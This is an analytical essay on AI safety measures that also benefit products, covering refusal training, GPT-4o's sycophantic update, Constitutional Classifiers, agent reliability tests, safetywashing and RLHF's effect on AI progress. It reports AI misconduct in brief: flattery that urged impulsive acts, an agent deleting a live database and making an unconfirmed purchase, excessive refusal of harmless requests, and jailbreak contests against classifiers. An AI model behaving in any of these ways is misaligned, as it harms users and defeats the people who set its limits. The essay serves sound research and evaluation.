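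The tax also varied a great deal between models. One built on DeepSeek's technology lost only one point on a test of graduate-level science after SafeChain training, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the training examples, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points on the same test with no gain in safety, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

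Huang's team used a deliberately simple procedure, so these figures show how much reasoning ability is lost through careless refusal training, not how much a large developer has to lose. Other researchers soon found methods that reduce the loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports similar safety with little loss of reasoning when training adjusts a small add-on instead of the model's original parameters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies had reduced the loss to a slight one but not eliminated it.

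Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, say that they have effectively eliminated it. Training moves a model's parameters in small steps, and the trouble starts when a step that improves safety points partly away from better reasoning. Their method calculates both directions, *s* for safety and *r* for reasoning, and removes the part of *s* that opposes *r*:

**Adjusted safety step = s − (s·r / |r|²) r, whenever s·r is negative**

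The remaining step is at right angles to *r*, so to a first approximation it leaves reasoning unchanged. The approximation worsens with larger steps, and Sun and colleagues give a formula for the worst case. In practice the losses were small. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93.

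But their definition of the tax covers only lost reasoning ability. On three sets of harmless requests, many of which merely look dangerous, the original model wrongly refused 4.67% on average. The safety-trained model refused 22.33%, even after extra training intended to prevent such refusals, and 47.67% without it. The requests are meant to provoke mistakes, so an ordinary user would meet far fewer. Even so, some of the loss now takes the form of unnecessary refusals instead of wrong answers, which is no better for a customer with a harmless question.

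RLHF earned its reputation as a safety measure that sells products by teaching models to do what people ask, which improved the products enormously. Developers now also use such training to teach models what to refuse. This has mostly made the products less useful, though researchers have learned to keep the loss small.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

InstructGPT's raters followed written instructions, whereas ChatGPT's users rate its answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, without guidance on what makes a good answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable, and said that training on these user ratings may have contributed.

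On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By the evening of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

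OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals shape a model during training, including signals for whether its answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

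Before launch, the faulty model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

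The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to hands-on testing. These are stated intentions, and the two accounts include no figures for how sycophantic the model was or how strongly users had preferred it.

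A sycophancy test that can stop a launch takes some staff time and occasionally causes a delay, but it would have spared OpenAI from publicly withdrawing an update within days of release. Whether this safety measure also counts as improving the product depends on when someone judges it. On the day of the A/B test, blocking the update would have meant withholding a version that users liked. A few days later, OpenAI thought the old version was better. Companies that rely on early user reactions will undervalue this kind of test, and the next section covers ways to catch that mistake.

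Ouyang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in 2022, noting that a business might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want. In both episodes the technique was training on human feedback. It improved the product when people gave feedback by comparing answers against instructions, and made it worse when a signal from users' immediate reactions gained too much influence.

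### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

Almost no customer would ask for the third measure, *classifiers*. These are separate AI models used only to recognise dangerous content, specifically help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic adds them to its models because determined people find the gaps that refusal training leaves. Safeguards of this kind were switched off in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

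In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway.

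Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. The company estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype refused far too often, so the team built a more lenient version. In automated tests, that version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

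The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, but the 0.38 points were measured on the later version, whose evidence of robustness came from automated tests. People sometimes quote the two figures together as if they described the same system.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on the older design. Across 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses, four of which they could exploit on every test question. The team replaced the older pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found two weaknesses in 226,000 queries, about half the previous rate, though two cases are too few to rule out luck. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

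They then reduced the computation it needed in two ways. A small classifier now checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In an intermediate version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the larger one. The final system also uses *linear probes*, simple calculations on the numbers that the main model produces internally while writing its answer. Because the model already produces these numbers, the probes need almost no extra computation.

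The expanded new classifier needed 50% more computing than the older design. The final system needs one-fortieth as much as that classifier, or about 1/27 as much as the older design. If the same ratio applies to the original 23.7% overhead, the overhead has fallen to just under 1%. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it act, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been dangerous, so the share of wrongful refusals would be no higher than that.

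Protection does not appear to have weakened. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 95%, which came from automated attempts rather than a contest among people. The design can still be beaten, since experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Evading the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, its accuracy on difficult science questions dropped from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

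These safeguards don't help a student who asks for help with chemistry homework. Anthropic does benefit, because Sharma and colleagues did the work under the company's frontier safety framework, and safeguards that satisfy the framework make a capable model easier to release. It benefits in this way only because it had already committed to the framework.

With B close to zero, the break-even probability p\* is C / (e·L), so it falls in proportion to cost. If computing was the main cost, p\* has fallen to about a twenty-seventh of what it was. If wrongful refusals mattered more, it has fallen to about an eighth. Either way, the same safeguard now makes sense at a much lower estimate of the risk. This assumes that *e* has stayed the same, and it leaves open how large *e* is. The 95% figure does not measure *e*, because a person blocked by one company's classifier can try another company's model.

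### Agents that stay within their authority

Customers have an obvious reason to want the fourth measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper also cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

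The deletion is a business loss for the database's owner and, for a safety team, a small example of an AI system ignoring a limit that people had set. The same behaviour could be disastrous in a more capable system with access to more important things. The owner and the safety team both want to know which actions the agent took without permission, how often this happens and how bad the worst case is, and they can find out from the same logs.

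The business also has money at stake in ordinary cases. An agent that completes 90% of tasks correctly can be useful to someone who checks its work. If it runs unattended and its failures are independent, it has only a 59% chance of getting five tasks in a row right. The customer then has to keep paying someone to check its work, which uses up much of the expected savings. A developer that makes this checking unnecessary can charge for the improvement.

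Rabanser and colleagues tested how close agents are to this. Their team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, so sceptics and safety teams both care about at least this one property. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One contains 165 general research tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the rest.

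Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail at random, changed the format of its data and asked how confident it was in its work. From this they calculated twelve scores, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency of outcome, for instance, depends on the share *q* of attempts at a task that succeed:

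**Outcome consistency = (2q − 1)², averaged over all tasks**

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, because the score measures dependability separately from ability. A manager can at least plan around an agent that always fails at the same thing.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents often failed to solve a problem again after solving it once, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also handled broken tools well but had trouble with reworded requests.

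Compliance with the rules improved more. In the airline simulation, the researchers counted unauthorised changes, wrong charges and refunds, failures to verify identity, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of company policy. The newest leading models committed these violations markedly less often than older ones, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common. Rabanser and colleagues think the uneven progress suggests that developers deliberately trained for safety and well-judged confidence but did less about consistency. That fits the idea that companies invest in what customers notice, though the study didn't test why the rates fell. It also covered few tasks and relied on a language model to judge the violations.

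The interests of customers and safety teams only partly overlap. An airline can absorb a wrong refund every few hundred calls, so it will stop paying for improvements once the average loss is small. A safety team worries most about rare, severe failures. The researchers calculate their safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. They keep this score out of the overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the other 1% would otherwise look excellent.

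Engineers' traditional measures have the same weakness. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes using incident reports to track the average time an AI system runs between failures. This would help buyers and regulators, but a simple average counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability doesn't guarantee alignment either, because an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Their tests also leave out deliberate attacks. The researchers warn that good scores could help to justify premature deployment, which is the same problem as the reassured managers in the first section. The tests meet the no-regret standard only if customers don't respond to good results by trusting the agent with more than the tests covered.

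This measure requires repeating and rewording each task, which takes at least ten runs where a standard benchmark needs one. Fixing the problems those runs reveal is an additional expense. Nobody in this study estimated the cost of the runs or the fixes.

### Costs and gains side by side

The table lists refusal training separately from InstructGPT because the two affected users so differently. A dagger (†) marks figures that come only from the measure's developers.

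| Measure | Cost | Product gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT, 2022) | About 1.6% of GPT-3's training compute†, plus data collection; small losses on some tests† | Raters preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time† | Invented facts down from 41% to 21% on some tasks†; easier to misuse |
| Refusal training, simple version (2025) | 7 or 31 points of reasoning accuracy | None measured | Harmful answers down from 60% to 31% or 1% |
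| Refusal training, *SAVeR²* (2026) | Under 1 point on general tests in a 7-billion-parameter model†; wrongful refusals up from 5% to 22% on tricky harmless requests† | None measured | Average safety score up from 44 to 93 in the same model† |
| Sycophancy tests that can block a launch (2025) | Staff time and delay; no figures | Avoids releases that users soon regret; no figures | Less encouragement of anger and impulsive acts; no figures |
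| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 23.7% more compute†; 0.38 points more refusals† | Almost none for users | Over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts refused, against 14% without† |
| Successor classifiers (2026) | Roughly 1% more compute, inferred from Anthropic's figures†; 0.05% of exchanges flagged† | Almost none for users | No complete universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours† |
| Keeping agents within their authority (2026) | At least ten test runs per task; training cost unknown | Less checking by staff and fewer costly errors; no figures | Markedly fewer rule violations in the newest models, from independent tests |

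## How can a real co-benefit be told from an apparent one?

A measure can look good in both the product and safety columns of that table and still be a poor use of a safety budget. The company may have planned the improvement anyway, or the safety score may have risen only because the model became more capable. Five questions catch the commonest mistakes:

1. Would the product team have done it anyway?
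2. Does the safety gain show up separately from general capability?
3. Does the product gain last after launch?
4. Does the measure still help when the harm is rare and users never see it?
5. Does it also speed up risky development or encourage riskier use?

The easiest question to ask is whether the product team would have paid for the measure anyway. If so, the public gets the safety gain whether or not the safety budget contributes, and that money should go elsewhere. The measures a company has failed to take are good evidence of what its product team won't fund. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk, so its ordinary product process evidently wasn't going to supply one.

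### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the standard tests for comparing models (benchmarks) that are meant to measure safety mostly measure how capable a model is. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that no single test would dominate. A standard technique called principal component analysis then found the set of weights that best separates the models from one another:

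**Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂**

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The single combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

The researchers then ran the models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between safety and capability. It is 100% if both rank the models in the same order, 0% if the orders are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

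| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
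| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that bypass restrictions | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied tracked capability closely. The more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic, so knowing what is right did not mean they acted on it. The researchers also set out the usual verbal arguments for and against most of the research areas, and found that these arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability.

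Their clearest example is *calibration*, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence c, the score splits into two parts:

**Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)**

Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer. It is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

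A safety gain can be real even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. But if larger models will bring that improvement anyway, a safety team should spend its money on something else. Ren and colleagues advise concentrating on problems that persist or worsen as models grow.

Their method is also better at judging benchmarks than at judging measures. The Brier score is misleading for comparing different models, but it can still show which of two calibration techniques works better on the same model. The cleanest way to judge a measure is therefore to compare one model with and without it, as in the refusal-training experiments above. Ren and colleagues object that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, so they prefer benchmarks that exclude capability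 by design.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes funding only safety projects whose correlation with capability stays below a set threshold. This would screen out capability work disguised as safety work, but it could also reward useless work, because a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything important.

### What later studies found

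The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are out of date, but the problem it identified has persisted. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks with the same label. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

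The newer study seems to contradict the older one, which found that most bias benchmarks were only weakly related to capability. The results depend heavily on the version of the test. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, the model is given only the fact that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a company could announce a fall in bias when only the model's reasoning had improved.

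Refusal benchmarks measured something separate from capability. But models that scored well on them tended to refuse too many harmless requests when tested for over-refusal, so a refusal score means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally, so a model that repeats a mistaken belief still counts as honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation between computing power and honesty was −59.9%). *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found the more familiar pattern, in which models that were better at following instructions generally also behaved more safely.

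A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score and the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science.

Their study also shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, AgentHarm scores seemed to trade off against the ability to recognise harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 is larger but still modest, so their weaker correlations deserve less trust than those near 90%.

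### Gains that fade and harms that nobody sees

Product teams often measure a gain within days, through ratings or an A/B test, and the GPT-4o update did well on both before OpenAI withdrew it. A company can catch this kind of mistake by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several weeks, then comparing how often people in each group undid the model's work or regretted following its advice. It can also test directly for a suspected fault, such as sycophancy. Sycophancy was worse in the more capable models of 2024, so a model that users like better isn't necessarily less sycophantic.

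Short trials also miss benefits that appear late. A one-week trial won't show the benefit of a measure that prevents an agent from deleting a customer's database months later.

Rare harms are harder to catch, because almost no customer experiences them. Suppose a model causes serious harm in one conversation per million. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of encountering the problem that year, and so has almost no reason to switch to a safer product. Testing is also difficult, because to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use.

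*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says the mismatch arises because mainstream AI research improves average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes. If a model passes 99.9% of a safety test, the 0.1% it fails is more informative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, likewise calls for sound probabilistic measures and a clear account of what tests cannot measure.

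Some harms fall on people other than the user. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon has no reason to complain, so product data can't show whether a measure prevents this kind of misuse. The evidence has to come from deliberate attacks on the safeguards, like those Anthropic paid people to attempt.

### Did human-feedback training speed up AI?

Safety work that improves a product may also bring dangerous systems closer. The usual example is RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solutions, and that several more ambitious proposals need the same components.

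He also thought the acceleration had been small. RLHF had mattered little to revenue so far, he argued, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF once it did matter. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

One commenter disagreed sharply, arguing that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and that RLHF was the main thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment and brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of its impact. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and the better underlying model. He estimated that the whole release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

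The evidence can't settle whether RLHF was commercially essential. OpenAI trained one model on highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF, but the two may also have differed in their underlying data, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of RLHF. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, behaved badly. One commenter took this as proof that RLHF was essential, but a reply argued that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot poorly.

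Another objection to Christiano was that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the acceleration. He answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters even if it would have happened eventually. That seems right, but it also applies to the commercial effects, because the work gave both alignment researchers and companies building products an earlier start.

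Christiano's more general defence was that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, by contrast, that faster development leaves less time at each level of capability, and so less safety progress before the next level arrives. Which view is right depends on whether a faster rush later would cancel out a delay now, and nobody has good evidence on that.

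Similar worries apply to other safety research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may themselves slow the development of capabilities, because developers can't make good use of uncontrollable systems to automate research. If so, solving those problems would speed up that development. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, feared that work on predicting new capabilities could also help to create dangerous ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour precisely could help malicious users, and asks for a short assessment of this danger in every technical alignment paper. It would be sensible to add a paragraph on whether the work could also accelerate capabilities.

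*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, however, points out that financial incentives may lead reckless developers to reject even convincing safety research, and the research would then restrain only careful developers. A measure with a real co-benefit is less vulnerable to this problem because even a reckless developer has a reason to adopt it.

### When safer systems invite more risk

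Even if a measure doesn't speed anything up, people may respond to it by taking more risk, which economists call *risk compensation*. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) begins with Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that American drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence is apparently especially strong for NASCAR drivers. For AI, Trammell suggests that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, but this is conjecture.

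He shows how far the effect could go with a simple model. A developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, x, after others have done an amount of safety work, s. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−x/s), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If all goes well, the system is worth x to the developer on top of k, the value of a world without it. The developer therefore maximises:

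**Expected value = (x + k) · exp(−x/s)**

The best choice is x = s − k, or zero if that is negative. Each additional unit of safety work therefore leads the developer to deploy one more unit of capability. If k is 1, the results are:

| Safety work, s | Capability deployed, x | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

In this example, more safety work makes catastrophe *more* likely, because it reduces the risk from each gain in capability and the developer responds by pursuing much more capability. If k is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. These results depend on the assumed formulas, and Trammell offers them as a way to think about the problem, without claiming that AI developers behave like this.

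The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint". Drivers can speed up only if they weren't already going as fast as the car allows. If developers are already building the most capable systems they can, they can't offset safety work by taking more risk, so the work reduces the risk. Trammell agreed that safety concerns weren't holding developers back much in 2024, but thought this could well change. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, in which safety improvements help most when companies aren't cautious, and small improvements may make cautious companies more reckless.

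The commenter also noted that much safety research shows people how large the risks are, which can make them more careful. Besides wasting money, safetywashing can make people less careful. If a misleading safety score convinces them that a measure has reduced the risk far more than it has, they may take on extra danger.

### One measure that passes and one that fails

Sycophancy tests that can block a launch do well on the five questions, at least for the harm they target. OpenAI's product process had no such test before the GPT-4o episode. Among 2024 models, greater capability made sycophancy worse, so companies couldn't count on larger models to solve the problem. The tests benefit users after launch, when they would otherwise start to regret the flattery, and they work even if users never notice the flattery. They give the model no new abilities and can delay a release.

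An ordinary sycophancy test will miss rare, severe cases, such as a model encouraging someone in a mental health crisis, unless its designers include them. And since OpenAI has promised to run sycophancy tests, funding them there now improves safety less than funding them at a developer that doesn't have them.

Further RLHF aimed at making answers more popular is a poor use of a safety budget. Product teams already pay for it, and the usual measures of its success correlate with capability (78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers). Approval can fade after launch, and people who rate everyday answers will rarely see a catastrophic one. Christiano and his critics agree that RLHF sped up AI development but disagree about how much.

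This verdict applies to spending more on RLHF today. Even so, InstructGPT made up far fewer facts than GPT-3. The original research should be judged separately, because before 2017 most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on costly human evaluations.

### Proposals that serve another goal

Advocates of AI safety laws face the same problem when they try to interest a government that has other priorities. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, describes how quickly official interest has faded, from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests looking for proposals that reduce AI risks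 and also "genuinely" serve other political goals. She gives three examples:

- **Defensive technology.** Governments could support technologies that reduce the risks from AI, such as AI-assisted vaccine development, which would also appeal to ministers who want growth and innovation.
- **Monitoring AI.** Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute help governments to understand dangerous capabilities, and can also identify useful applications and threats from abroad.
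- **Crisis preparedness.** Plans for a serious AI incident, such as a wave of cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, would be useful even to governments that doubt the more extreme risks.

One way to test a claimed co-benefit is to ask whether the ministry responsible for that area would still choose the proposal over its usual alternatives if AI risk were left out of the argument. Crisis preparedness probably does best on this test, because a plan for restoring power after a cyberattack is useful whoever carries out the attack. A health ministry might well fund AI tools that speed up vaccine development, though the same tools could perhaps also help someone design a pathogen. Monitoring is less certain to pass, because a ministry that only wanted to spot business opportunities could probably find a cheaper way to do so.

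Whittlestone warns against using another goal as a pretext to "shoehorn in" safety policies, because she considers integrity vital in policy advocacy. Pretexts are also risky in practice. If advocates promote a testing institute as a source of business intelligence without saying that its main purpose is to test for dangerous capabilities, ministers can reasonably cut the staff who do that testing. For measures without an honest second purpose, Whittlestone recommends making the safety case openly, and drafting regulations now so that they are ready if an AI incident changes the political mood.

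## How do AI developers choose between safety measures?

Safety teams inside AI companies also have to win support for measures that can't honestly be justified by any benefit other than safety. Their main tool is the frontier safety framework, which ties required safeguards to what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025.

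All twelve developers describe safeguards for released models. Eleven describe how they will protect their *model weights*, the parameters that a thief could use to run a model without its safeguards. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and eight say when they would halt development. OpenAI, for example, has two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

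These policies let a company act without agreeing on the probability of a disaster, because its staff can debate the model's capabilities instead. But that probability still matters when setting the threshold. Safeguards cost money, so whoever sets the threshold has already judged, at least roughly, how much danger justifies the expense.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic, for example, bases its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on what a model can do. A model reaches the lowest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, control over which trusted users are exempt from them, a continuing search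 for jailbreaks, and security controls. It calls these measures ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the package in May 2025. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise a dangerous virus (reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). No test had settled how high the risk was. Explaining a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to argue that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported didn't resolve this, partly because more powerful models come out before such a trial ends.

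Anthropic turned on the safeguards because it could no longer rule the danger out, which takes much less evidence than showing that a model had crossed the threshold. It could be this cautious because the safeguards were fairly cheap. The company says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". A measure with a low break-even probability is worth adopting on ambiguous evidence. A measure that would halt the company for a year needs much better evidence, which these tests have not produced.

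Cost also affects these decisions in less visible ways. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. If a competitor has a markedly better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but only if it can do so at comparable or lower cost. The policy gives no figure for what counts as too costly.

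Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the changes, that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". This is close to ranking measures by their safety benefit per dollar. He argues that burdensome rules that achieve little take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, tempt everyone else to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, and can turn people against safety work in general. A company may be biased when it judges how much a measure hurts its own business. Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but he thinks rigid ones are harder to get right than he once believed.

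His account also shows how a written target changes what people work on. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Getting the classifiers to work then took help from many teams with other priorities, including those that run the production systems, answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and deal with the partners who sell access to Anthropic's models. Karnofsky doubts that this would have happened without something like the policy, but he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort.

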